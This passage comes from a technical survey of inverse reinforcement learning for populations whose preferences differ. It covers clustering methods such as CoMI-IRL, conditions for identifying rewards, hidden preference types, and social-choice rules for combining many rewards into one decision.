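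In one test, a simulated point had to go around a barrier to reach a goal, and the goal differed between demonstrations. With the barrier in its usual place, PEMIRL did about as well as methods that only copy behaviour. Yu and colleagues then gave each method a demonstration with a new goal and moved the barrier to the other side. All the copied policies, including PEMIRL's own, kept heading for the old gap and scored about −29. A new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward scored −9.0, fairly close to the −5.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. A policy trained on a single reward without a code scored −29.1, because that reward had averaged the different goals.

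The mutual-information term was essential. Removing it lowered the score from −14.1 to −39.2 in a separate test with the moved barrier. The size of the code mattered much less: the goals called for three numbers, but codes of one, three or five numbers all beat the copied policies.

The demonstrators were again trained policies that differed only in their goals, so the code could not reflect differences in skill or knowledge. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which builds on this approach, allows tasks to differ in their rewards, their starting points and how actions change the state, so one code has to cover people's circumstances as well as their goals.

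### Grouping first and learning rewards afterwards

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to learning the groups and the imitation together because, if the result is poor, it is hard to tell which of the two failed. Methods such as Ess-InfoGAIL also need the number of codes in advance. Likelihood-based mixtures group trajectories by the rewards that could explain them. The paper's method, CoMI-IRL, instead groups trajectories that look alike, then infers a reward to explain each group.

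The first step turns each trajectory into a list of 32 numbers, using a transformer. The training is contrastive, which means that it pulls matching items together and pushes others apart. The algorithm passes each trajectory through the network twice, with different units randomly switched off, and gets two slightly different lists, $z$ and $z'$. It then lowers

$$-\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(z,z')/\kappa}}{\sum_k e^{\text{sim}(z,z_k)/\kappa}},$$

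where sim is the cosine similarity of two lists, the sum covers the other lists in the batch (including $z'$), and $\kappa$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the two versions have a similarity of 0.9. If three other lists each have a similarity of 0.1 to $z$, the loss is 0.47. If their similarity falls to −0.5, the loss falls to 0.17.

Further terms pull short segments of a trajectory towards the whole trajectory and towards each other. On Reacher, adding these terms raised agreement with the true grouping from 0.44 to 0.82.

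The second step links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours in a graph. If the graph has separate pieces, each piece is a cluster. Otherwise, an algorithm looks for densely connected communities, and the method keeps the grouping that changes least when the settings change slightly. Finally, either generative adversarial imitation learning or adversarial inverse reinforcement learning fits a separate reward to each cluster.

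Mone and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots. Reacher and Pusher (an arm that pushes a cylinder) each had six goals. Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah each had three: moving forwards, moving backwards and balancing. For each goal, the researchers trained a policy and recorded 100 demonstrations from it. Ess-InfoGAIL also received labels for about 1% of the data. The table shows normalised mutual information with the true grouping, averaged over five runs. The last column is for k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, applied to the original trajectories.

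| Task (true number of goals) | CoMI-IRL | Ess-InfoGAIL, 3 codes | 6 codes | 12 codes | k-means, correct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (6) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Pusher (6) | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker (3) | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Hopper (3) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah (3) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

CoMI-IRL did at least as well as every alternative without being told the number of goals. On Pusher and Hopper, k-means also found the true groups when given the correct number, so those tasks were easy. On the other three tasks, CoMI-IRL's advantage came from the learned vectors.

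Ess-InfoGAIL did worse whenever it had the wrong number of codes. With too few codes, some of the drop was unavoidable, since three groups can't score more than 0.76 against six equal ones. The test with too many codes was harsh because the researchers created the extra categories by duplicating labelled trajectories, which presumably gave the network identical examples with different labels. Every goal also had the same number of demonstrations, so Ess-InfoGAIL's ability to learn unequal shares didn't help it.

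Better groups don't guarantee accurate rewards. Mone and colleagues compared each learned reward with the true one using a distance called EPIC, which first removes differences that don't affect the best behaviour. If $r$ is the correlation between the two rewards after this adjustment, the distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}},$$

so 0 is a perfect match and 0.71 means no correlation at all. In the table, the first two columns differ only in the algorithm that fitted a reward to each cluster. Ess-InfoGAIL is based on generative adversarial imitation learning, so the second column gives the fairer comparison.

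| Task | CoMI-IRL, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | CoMI-IRL, adversarial imitation | Ess-InfoGAIL, correct number of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Hopper | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Reacher, one cluster | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Reacher, two clusters combined | 0.54 | 0.62 | – |

On Hopper, both methods grouped the demonstrations perfectly, but the rewards they learned by adversarial imitation had almost no correlation with the true rewards. Switching to adversarial inverse reinforcement learning helped on Hopper, though the resulting distance of 0.56 from the true reward still corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.4. On Reacher, a reward learned from one of CoMI-IRL's clusters was further from the true reward than Ess-InfoGAIL's was, even though CoMI-IRL grouped the demonstrations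 much better.

### Are behavioural clusters preferences?

In Reacher, CoMI-IRL found twelve clusters, although the researchers had built in six goals. A two-joint arm can usually reach the same point with its elbow bent either way, and the method split each goal's demonstrations into one cluster for each posture. For the first goal, the average elbow angle was −0.92 radians in one cluster and 1.96 in the other.

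The split also accounts for the score of 0.84. Dividing each of six equal groups in half gives twelve groups that score 0.84 against the original six, even if no group mixes trajectories with different goals.

The true reward depended only on how close the fingertip was to the target, but a reward fitted to elbow-up demonstrations penalised elbow-down ones. When Mone and colleagues took the higher of the two clusters' rewards at each point, the distance from the true reward fell from 0.71 to 0.54. They relate this to models that split a reward into a shared task and a personal strategy. But combining the clusters requires knowing which ones share a goal, which a user with only the recordings would have to work out.

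Mone and colleagues see the twelve clusters as an advantage because they reveal structure that nobody had specified. The clusters also give the user more control. CoMI-IRL produced one elbow-up and one elbow-down policy for each goal, so a user could choose the posture that keeps a robot arm clear of a shelf. Ess-InfoGAIL mostly settled on one posture per goal, with no way to select the other.

Twelve clusters are too many to describe what the demonstrators want, though, because each pair came from a single policy with a single reward. The posture may not even have been a strategy. In Fu and colleagues' version of Reacher, which Mone and colleagues followed, the elbow starts at a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way, so the arm may have kept the bend it started with.

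A posture or a route reflects a preference if the person would give something up to keep it. Whether two people behave alike is weak evidence of whether they share a preference. Two people who only want the fastest route to work will drive on different roads if they live on opposite sides of town, and grouping by behaviour may separate them. Two neighbours may take the same motorway every day, one to save time and the other to avoid junctions. Grouping by behaviour would put them together, and a reward fitted to their cluster couldn't predict what each would do if the motorway became slow.

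Grouping by reward puts the two commuters in the same group if the model includes the right features, because a single preference for speed makes both their routes likely. It still can't separate the neighbours while they behave alike.

Splitting people who share a reward can also discard useful evidence. Ramponi and colleagues' method recovered the correct weights only by combining demonstrators who avoided the puddle but set off in opposite directions, and a method that groups by behaviour first could easily have separated them. Extra clusters also add computing time. Fitting a reward to one Reacher cluster took about 14 minutes, so twelve would take nearly three hours unless they ran in parallel.

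Researchers who leave the number of clusters open must still decide how different two behaviours must be to count as separate. In CoMI-IRL, that depends on the training and the graph settings. When Mone and colleagues trained the method on two behaviours and added a third later, it produced four or five clusters on each of Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah. The method also treats very small clusters as noise. With 600 trajectories, the minimum size is 12, or 2% of the data, so a small minority with a strong preference could be lost before reward learning begins.

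Behaviour-first grouping still has practical advantages. It doesn't need hand-made features, and researchers can inspect the clusters before fitting any rewards. Likelihood-based methods that infer the number of types are often too slow for continuous movements. Mone and colleagues estimated that one such method with a neural reward would take about 50 hours per round on Reacher. A faster version without planning failed to separate the goals.

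Researchers could keep these advantages by treating the clusters as provisional. They could fit one reward to two clusters together and check whether it predicts new trajectories from both as well as separate rewards do. If it does, the clusters provide no evidence of different preferences. As a related step, Mone and colleagues suggest studying how clusters are related before learning their rewards, partly to detect groups that the method has split too finely.

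Mone and colleagues tested CoMI-IRL on trained policies, not people. Each "population" consisted of three or six policies with clearly different goals, whereas people's preferences may differ only slightly and their behaviour also varies with skill, mood and circumstances. The researchers call for a user study with real-world data and suggest comparing the clusters with what people say they intended.

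## What the data can reveal about who wants what

Recorded behaviour alone can't always reveal what people wanted, even with a perfect model and unlimited data, because different preferences can lead to exactly the same choices. Telling those preferences apart requires further assumptions or a different kind of observation. One way to check a learned reward is to ask people what they wanted.

### One person's reward

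Suppose we had watched one driver for so long that we knew the exact probability of every turn in every situation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards would still be possible. They assume that the demonstrator maximises discounted reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of each choice, so a larger $\lambda$ means more random behaviour. If the driver's policy is $\pi$, the possible rewards are exactly those of the form

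$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, v(s'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$, and $v(s)$ can be any number we like for each state. With $\lambda$ equal to 1, setting every $v(s)$ to zero gives the logarithm of the policy, which is the reward that Rawat and Rust used to fit any behaviour perfectly.

For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and there is a village on the driver's way. Adding 10 points to every action taken in the village and subtracting 9 from every action that leads into it doesn't change the driver's behaviour, because the 10 points come one step later and so are worth 9 at the moment of entering. But suppose roadworks then start diverting half of the main road's traffic through the village. Taking the main road never used to lead there, so it doesn't carry the 9-point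 penalty, and under the altered reward the diversion adds 4.5 points to the value of taking it. Anyone using the altered reward would wrongly predict that the driver will start to favour the main road.

A reward for $n$ states with $k$ actions each consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one, so $n$ numbers remain free. On a road network the size of Pittsburgh's, with a separate reward for every turn, behaviour would leave about 300,000 of the 900,000 numbers undetermined.

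Observing the same reward at work in a second environment can remove this freedom. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant, which never affects choices. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that researchers can check on a computer. Each environment gives its own expression for the same reward, with its own unknown $v$. Setting the two expressions equal for every state and action gives $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknowns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

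$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1,$$

where $P^j_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $j$, and the rank is the number of equations that add new information. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was 35, as required, every time. The condition also held on a grid of 100 cells where moves went astray more often in one environment than in the other.

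Identifying the reward from demonstrations fails whenever the state includes something that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather. A driver may love sunshine, but choosing a road doesn't change the weather, so no number of environments or demonstrators can reveal that preference. Such gaps may do little harm. In a grid with changing winds, Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward, but the rewards compatible with four demonstrators, each facing different winds, led to the right behaviour under a new wind pattern.

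A simple reward is easier to determine because it has fewer unknown numbers. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest, with 400 states. When the reward could take any value for each state and action, two environments gave a rank of 552, well short of the 799 needed. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and investment), the same two environments were enough to determine the weights exactly. This depends on having the right features. If one is missing or wrong, the equations may still have a unique solution, but it won't be what the firm wants.

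Combining data from different demonstrators requires them to share a reward, which is doubtful when preferences differ. To learn the reward of someone with unusual tastes, we need to observe that same person in a second environment, for example by watching a driver before and after a bridge closes. Rolland and colleagues suggest this kind of data and note that it is common in economics and finance, where conditions constantly change.

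### Strong preferences or consistent choices

Cao and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as known. Doubling both $\lambda$ and every reward doubles the demonstrator's objective, which changes no choice in any environment. If $\lambda$ is unknown, demonstrations in more environments therefore can't separate the size of a person's weights from the consistency of their choices.

Suppose one driver loses 0.2 points per minute and 2 points per toll, with a $\lambda$ of 1. Another loses 0.4 points per minute and 4 per toll, with a $\lambda$ of 2. They behave identically, and both would accept up to ten extra minutes to avoid a toll. We can infer that exchange rate from their behaviour, but not how much either driver minds the delay or the toll.

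Most methods fix $\lambda$, which measures how reliably a person acts on their preferences, at 1 for everyone. When a model finds that people's weights vary widely, some of that variation may therefore be in reliability. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf require each person's rewards to add up to one, which avoids the problem only by assuming how much each person cares compared with others.

### Hidden types in anonymous data

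Even without these problems, a record of anonymous choices may not show what types of people produced it. In the puddle example, two equal groups with weights of −3 and +3 produce shares of 47.6% on the left, 4.7% in the middle and 47.6% on the right. A population in which 51.8% have a weight of −2.5 and 48.2% have a weight of about 4.05 produces the same shares. So does a population of identical walkers who like both sides equally and dislike the middle. If we see each walker pass only one puddle and never learn who they are, observing more walkers will only make our estimates of these three shares more precise.

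Seeing each person more than once helps, though twice may not be enough. In the town where half of all trips use the motorway, a driver who used it yesterday has an 80% chance of using it today. Two equally common types of driver would produce these figures if one type took the motorway on 88.7% of trips and the other on 11.3%. The figures would also be the same if 60% of drivers took it on 81.6% of their trips and the other 40% took it on 2.6% of theirs.

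A third trip separates these two towns. In the first, 35% of drivers take the motorway three times running, compared with 32.6% in the second. In general, let $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ be the shares of drivers who take the motorway on one trip out of one, two out of two and three out of three. If there are two types, their probabilities of taking the motorway are the solutions of

$$x^2 - \frac{m_3 - m_1 m_2}{m_2 - m_1^2}\,x + \frac{m_1 m_3 - m_2^2}{m_2 - m_1^2} = 0.$$

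For the first town this is $x^2 - x + 0.1 = 0$, which gives 88.7% and 11.3%. The average, $m_1$, then determines how common each type is. With $K$ types and a choice between two roads, the same approach needs $2K-1$ trips per driver, because there are $K$ probabilities and $K-1$ shares to find.

Several choices by the same person can come from a single recording. A walk past three puddles contains three choices, which is why the mixture in the earlier three-puddle example could recover the walkers' weights. But with only the minimum number of choices per person, we may need a great many people. We would need about 1,600 drivers to tell 35% from 32.6% with reasonable confidence. With 20 trips from each driver, a few dozen drivers would clearly show that some nearly always take the motorway and others hardly ever do.

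This calculation assumes that each driver's choices are independent once we know their type, but habits can violate that assumption. Suppose everyone in the town is alike and repeats yesterday's choice 80% of the time. As in the first town, with its two stable types, half of all trips use the motorway, and a driver who used it yesterday has an 80% chance of using it today. The order of choices over three days distinguishes the two cases. With stable types, the sequences motorway–motorway–coast and motorway–coast–motorway are equally common, at 5% each. With habit, the first makes up 8% and the second 2%.

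Economists have long worried about this distinction because it affects policy. Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, explain that a temporary measure can have lasting effects if past choices influence later ones, but not if people just have stable differences. For example, a week without tolls might create new motorway users if drivers form habits, whereas drivers with two fixed types of preference would all go back to their usual road.

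In 2009, Kasahara and Shimotsu gave general conditions under which repeated observations identify hidden types, without assuming a particular formula for each type's behaviour. Chen and colleagues' 2026 work addresses the computation needed to estimate the types. Like other mixture methods, theirs uses expectation-maximisation, and it would normally have to solve a planning problem for every type in every round. They stop solving each problem after a few steps, and prove that this gives exactly the same final estimates as solving it fully when rewards are linear in their weights, for two common ways of setting up the planning problem.

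They applied the method to records of British households' cola purchases, with up to ten types in each of three income groups. Fitting ten types took about five minutes on average. Compared with the mixture, a model with only one type understated by up to 85% how strongly purchases respond to price, and by up to 90% the money needed to compensate households for a tax on sugary drinks. Although these are the largest gaps found, not typical ones, they show that ignoring hidden types can badly distort an estimate of who loses from a policy.

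### Preference, foresight or knowledge

A mixture model fitted to behaviour will find stable groups whether their members differ in what they want, what they know or how far ahead they look, so a hidden type doesn't have to be a preference. Chen and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Keane and Wolpin of young men's careers, in which unobserved endowments, such as the skills they started with, accounted for 90% of the variation in lifetime utility.

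A small example shows how hard it is to separate patience, tastes and beliefs. At a junction, drivers can take a main road worth 1 point, or a lane that is worth nothing at first but leads one step later to a view worth 2 points. Carla has a discount factor of 0.9, so the lane is worth 1.8 points to her, and she takes it 69% of the time. Dan takes it only 35% of the time. He may be impatient, with a discount factor of 0.2. He may be as patient as Carla but value the view at only 0.44 points. Or he may share her patience and tastes but think there is only a 22% chance that the lane has a view. In all three cases, the lane is worth about 0.4 points to him. The table shows how often he would take the lane in each case if someone put up a sign announcing the view, or if the view were at the start of the lane.

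| Explanation for Dan's choices | Now | With a sign | With the view at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience | 35% | 35% | 73% |
| Less interest in views | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Doubt about the view | 35% | 69% | 73% |

More data from the original junction would never separate these explanations, but the two changes together do.

Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward that explains any given policy at any discount factor below 1. So if every demonstrator may have a different reward, behaviour in one environment can't rule out any planning horizon for anyone. A model that fixes the discount factor will therefore represent differences in how far ahead people plan as differences in what they want.

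It is easier to infer how far ahead demonstrators plan if we assume they share a reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied demonstrators who want the same thing but have different, unknown discount factors. The paper's example is intensive care doctors, some of whom take patients off ventilators sooner because they put more weight on immediate changes.

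In one of Yao and colleagues' simulated tasks, demonstrators chose between a likely small reward and a less likely large one. With two demonstrators, for every pair of discount factors the researchers tried, some reward reproduced both policies perfectly, and about 40% of these rewards predicted behaviour in new tasks poorly. With three demonstrators, only the true discount factors allowed a perfect match, in this task and two others. Each extra demonstrator adds more equations than unknowns, provided all demonstrators share the same reward. These tests used exact policies. With real data, a model can only match behaviour approximately, so more combinations of horizons and rewards will fit. The researchers leave the case where demonstrators differ in both horizons and rewards to future work.

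Small errors in modelling a demonstrator's foresight or knowledge may not matter much. Hong and colleagues tested demonstrators with such biases in simple grids and in a computer game about landing a spacecraft. When the assumed model was nearly right, the inferred reward was too, even with a bias estimated from real people's play. But they assume that the data would determine the reward if the model were exactly right, so their result doesn't help with a case like Dan's, where three explanations fit equally well.

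### Estimating skill along with preferences

Some methods estimate each person's skill and reward together. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) define expertise as the ability to choose actions that serve one's own objective, and measure it by how random the person's choices are. In their simulations, people steered a robot across a map with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. The reward was linear in five features. To separate skill from strength of preference, they considered only sets of reward weights with the same total size.

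The researchers compared estimating skill and preferences jointly with methods that assumed a wrong skill level or wrong preferences. A wrong assumption about either one distorted the estimate of the other, and joint estimation was usually much closer to the truth. The test favoured joint estimation because the true combination of skill and preferences was always among its candidates, while the other methods had to use a wrong value. Joint estimation got worse when the researchers left the true combination out. It also had trouble telling two levels of low skill apart after 20 trajectories, but improved with 40.

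Fixing the total size of the weights assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall, so someone who barely minds which route the robot takes will look like a novice. People can also be inexpert without making random mistakes. A model that equates skill with consistency will wrongly classify a driver as an expert if they always take a longer route because they have never heard of the shortcut.

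*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* avoids modelling mistakes as noise. Its method assumes that one true reward exists, and that for each demonstrator $k$ we know an upper limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how far they fall short of the best possible behaviour. If $d_k$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, the method keeps only the rewards $r$ for which

$$\max_d \; r \cdot d - r \cdot d_k \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

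where the maximum is over all possible occupancy measures. The remaining rewards form the feasible set. Each new demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. To choose one reward from the set, the method looks for the largest gap between the demonstrators' average behaviour and that of a poor baseline policy.

A reward can be learned from demonstrators who are all far from optimal if they know different things. One experiment used a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the policy that was optimal for the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy model, the shortfall only fell from 0.564 to 0.550, because that model favoured whatever most demonstrators did.

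The researchers also prove that maximum-entropy fits can stay wrong by a constant amount even when each demonstrator has their own noise level, provided the levels are set in advance. Their proof uses a choice between two actions, such as taking a shortcut or a long road, with rewards that can't be negative and add up to one. Suppose the shortcut is truly better. One driver takes it 95% of the time, and we know this driver falls short by at most 0.05. Another 40 drivers always take the long road, and we know only that they fall short by at most 1, which rules out nothing.

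Let $\Delta$ be the shortcut's reward minus the long road's, and let the noise settings make the good driver ten times as sensitive to it as the others. The maximum-entropy fit then maximises

$$0.95 \log \sigma(10\Delta) + 0.05 \log \sigma(-10\Delta) + 40 \log \sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The last term dominates, so the best fit is $\Delta = -1$, which gives the long road all the reward. The feasible set contains only values of $\Delta$ above about −0.05, so the shortcut is either better or almost as good. Making the good driver's noise setting more extreme wouldn't correct the maximum-entropy fit if there were enough other drivers. Estimating the noise levels from the data wouldn't help either, because a shared preference for the long road explains the 40 drivers' perfectly consistent choices far better than random choice does.

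But the 40 drivers may like the long road. The record could mean that all the drivers share one reward and 40 of them don't know about the shortcut, or that there are two types of driver and all of them are doing what they want. The feasible-set method supports the first explanation because we assumed that the 40 drivers might be badly wrong and that the other driver could not be. If we had applied the limit of 0.05 to the 40 drivers instead, the method would have favoured the long road. Telling the drivers about the shortcut and watching whether they switch would distinguish the two explanations better than any further analysis of the record.

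When preferences do differ, the method's output does not clearly show it. Suppose one person always goes left and another always goes right, and we declare both to be within 0.05 of optimal. The feasible set then contains the rewards under which the values of left and right differ by at most 0.05. This set is never empty, because a constant reward makes all behaviour optimal. Two people with strong and opposite wishes therefore end up with a reward under which left and right are almost equally good, much as they would in a pooled fit.

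### When differences between people help

Differences between people can also make a model easier to learn, most clearly when everyone shares the same basic rewards and only the weights differ. In the earlier example, Ana cared mostly about speed and Ben mostly about comfort, and their combined data revealed that an action scored 4 for speed and 1 for comfort. Data from any number of people who cared equally about both could not have distinguished those scores from 2.5 for each.

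Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, makes this idea precise for language models that learn from people's preferences between answers. The results concern these comparisons and not demonstrations, and the system always knows which user it is dealing with. User $i$'s reward is again $w_i \cdot \phi$, a weighted sum of shared basic rewards. If $g$ is the error in an estimate of $\phi$, its visibility across the population is

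$$\mathbb{E}\big[g^\top G\, g\big], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[w_i w_i^\top\big].$$

This is the average squared error that $g$ causes in users' rewards when their weights are right. If a model estimated 2.5 for both scores in the example above, $g$ would be (−1.5, 1.5). This causes no error for someone with equal weights, but an error of −0.9 for Ana, who puts 80% of the weight on speed. Kang's diversity condition requires that this average not shrink to zero for errors that would change which answer is best. The condition holds if users' weights vary in every direction, because any error in the scores then changes the reward of at least some users.

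Kang proves that, under this diversity condition, the total reward users lose to bad recommendations stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. Without it, the total loss for some populations must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Diversity is therefore necessary and sufficient for learning this fast. A system can still learn without it, since one whose total loss grows only logarithmically makes mistakes less and less often.

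The necessity half of the result may also apply only narrowly. Kang assumes that every user's best answer beats all the others by at least a fixed margin, so an error that barely changes any user's estimated rewards should leave the same answer first. The assumptions therefore seem to guarantee the condition for existing users. Diversity probably matters more for new users, whose weights may depend on a distinction that nobody in the data cared about.

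In a simulation with 10 users and 10 basic rewards, the system made most of its mistakes early on, as the theory predicts. The users were diverse by design, so the test doesn't show how the system performs when users are alike.

When a user compares two finished answers, nothing follows the choice, so the preference depends only on the two answers' rewards. A driver's choice of turn depends on both the reward of the road itself and the rewards of everything it leads to. To learn shared basic rewards from differences between drivers, as we can from differences between users, we would first have to separate those two parts for each driver, either by observing the driver in more than one environment or by assuming a simple enough reward.

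## Turning many rewards into one decision

Suppose a model has correctly recovered the rewards of all the drivers who travel between two towns. Of these drivers, 70% care only about speed, with weights of (5, 0), and 30% care only about scenery, with weights of (0, 5). As before, the fast route scores (1, 0), the scenic route (0, 1), the middling route (0.4, 0.4) and the newly opened compromise route (0.6, 0.6). If the drivers have to share a bus, someone must choose its route, and knowing everyone's reward doesn't determine which route to choose.

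### Rules for choosing

The simplest option is to decide separately for each person. A navigation app can send each driver down their own favourite road, which is worth 5 points to that driver. A compromise is to give each group of similar people its own policy. In simulated robot tasks, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* found that this served people better than one policy trained on everyone's pooled preferences, both on average and for the worst-off.

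Accurate rewards are not enough to serve people separately, because some rewards are hard for a robot to learn from. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained simulated robots for 12 scripted users. When each user's robot learned separately, average satisfaction was 0.34 for a running robot whose users wanted different speeds and 0.18 for a hopping robot whose users wanted different speeds and heights. Starting one user's training from a policy already learned for another raised these scores to 0.51 and 0.33.

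The bus must take one route for everyone. One rule is to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards, or equivalently the average. The fast route is worth 3.5 points on average and the compromise 3.0, so the bus takes the fast route and the scenery drivers get nothing. Another rule is to make the worst-off person as well off as possible, which selects the compromise, worth 3 points to everybody. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relates these two rules to the economist John Harsanyi, who defended the sum, and the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for protecting the worst-off.

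Other rules fall between the two. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes the generalised Gini rule, which sorts people from worst-off to best-off and gives more weight to those at the bottom. It also describes Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards, so the result is zero if anyone gets nothing.

The planner could also match the population's mix by running the bus along the fast route on 70% of days and the scenic route on 30%. The table shows how many points per trip each of the two types of driver gets under each rule.

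| Rule | Decision | Speed drivers | Scenery drivers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve each separately | Everyone's favourite | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Maximise the sum | Fast route | 5.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Nash welfare | Fast on 25% of days, compromise on 75% | 3.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Protect the worst-off | Compromise | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Reproduce the mix | Fast on 70% of days, scenic on 30% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

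Reproducing the mix does worst on average because each day's route suits only some of the passengers. Reproducing it makes more sense for a system that should offer variety, such as one that suggests stories or pictures. Such a system has to sample from the mix, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that training a policy to maximise a reward can narrow its behaviour even when the reward supports a wider range.

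A rule that only minimised inequality could leave everyone worse off. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who could bear costs of 1 and 2, or of 3 and 3. The second option scores better on the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. The worst-off rule avoids this mistake because it is based on how well off people are, not on the gaps between them.

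### Acting when the type is uncertain

The sum also arises when a system serves a single person whose type it doesn't know. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues derived this in 2011. Suppose the system has watched a new driver make one trip and used Bayes' rule, as in the guessing step of a mixture model, to find the probability $p_k$ that the driver belongs to type $k$. If a policy $\pi$ has occupancy measure $x^\pi$, its value under reward $r_k$ is the sum of $x^\pi_{sa}\, r_k(s,a)$ over all states and actions. The best policy maximises the expected value across types, and changing the order of the sums gives

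$$\sum_k p_k \sum_{s,a} x^\pi_{sa}\, r_k(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} x^\pi_{sa} \Big(\sum_k p_k\, r_k(s,a)\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the value of the same policy under a single reward, the probability-weighted average in the brackets. The system can therefore average the rewards and solve one ordinary planning problem.

If we see a driver take the scenic route once, while only the original three routes are open, the probability that they care about scenery rises from 30% to 98%. The average weights become about (0.1, 4.9), and the best recommendation is the scenic route. But both types take the middling route equally often, so seeing a driver take it leaves the probability at 30%. The average weights stay at (3.5, 1.5), and the best recommendation is the fast route.

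The derivation assumes that the system won't learn more before it acts. Finding out what the driver wants would raise the expected reward from 3.5 points to 5, so asking would be worthwhile if the penalty for it were less than 1.5 points.

For a decision that affects everyone, the same algebra applies with each type's share of the population, $\rho_k$, in place of its probability. If each reward is linear, the average is linear too:

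$$\sum_k \rho_k\, w_k \cdot f(s,a) = \Big(\sum_k \rho_k w_k\Big) \cdot f(s,a).$$

One list of weights can thus express the summed interests of people who disagree completely, without any extra capacity. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses this to combine stakeholders' views on how to allocate donated hearts. It learns a list of weights for each stakeholder, scales the lists to the same length, and averages them.

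A single linear reward can produce the same choice as the worst-off rule. If the two types counted equally, the average weights would be (2.5, 2.5), and the compromise would be best. But the weighting that matches that rule depends on which roads are open, so the planner would have to recalculate it whenever a road opened or closed, whereas the weights for the sum stay the same.

### The average reward and the pooled reward

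One linear reward can express the sum of everyone's interests, but fitting one to everyone's pooled trips doesn't find that reward. For this population's trips on the original three routes, the maximum-entropy fit has weights of about (11.6, 10.7), whereas the population's average weights are (3.5, 1.5).

| Route | Value under the average reward | Value under the pooled reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3.5 | 11.6 |
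| Scenic | 1.5 | 10.7 |
| Middling | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| Compromise | 3.0 | 13.4 |

The average reward measures how much the drivers value each route, while the pooled reward only reproduces the traffic. Reproducing the traffic requires large weights, which again make the compromise look best.

In this example, the pooled reward and the worst-off rule agree only by coincidence. If 95% of drivers cared only about speed, the pooled reward would still favour the compromise, even though the fast route would average 4.75 points and the compromise 3.

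The pooled reward also depends on which roads were open when the trips were recorded. If the compromise route had already been open, the pooled weights would have been about (1.5, 0.1), which favour the fast route. Everyone's preferences would have been the same, and the average weights would still have been (3.5, 1.5).

To find the average reward, we have to separate the drivers' rewards before combining them. A mixture model or a model with individual weights recovers the different rewards, and averaging them gives the right weights. This requires data that can identify the average, such as several trips from each driver.

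### Comparing one person's points with another's

Adding rewards together makes sense only if a point means the same for everyone. If we double the scenery drivers' weights to (0, 10), the average weights become (3.5, 3.0). The compromise is then worth 3.9 points and the fast route still 3.5, so the bus changes route.

We can't tell from a person's behaviour whether to double their rewards, because stronger preferences combined with less consistent choices lead to the same behaviour. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, raise the same problem for people who always act optimally, since doubling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. They add that economists and moral philosophers have long doubted that there is a universal scale for comparing people's wellbeing.

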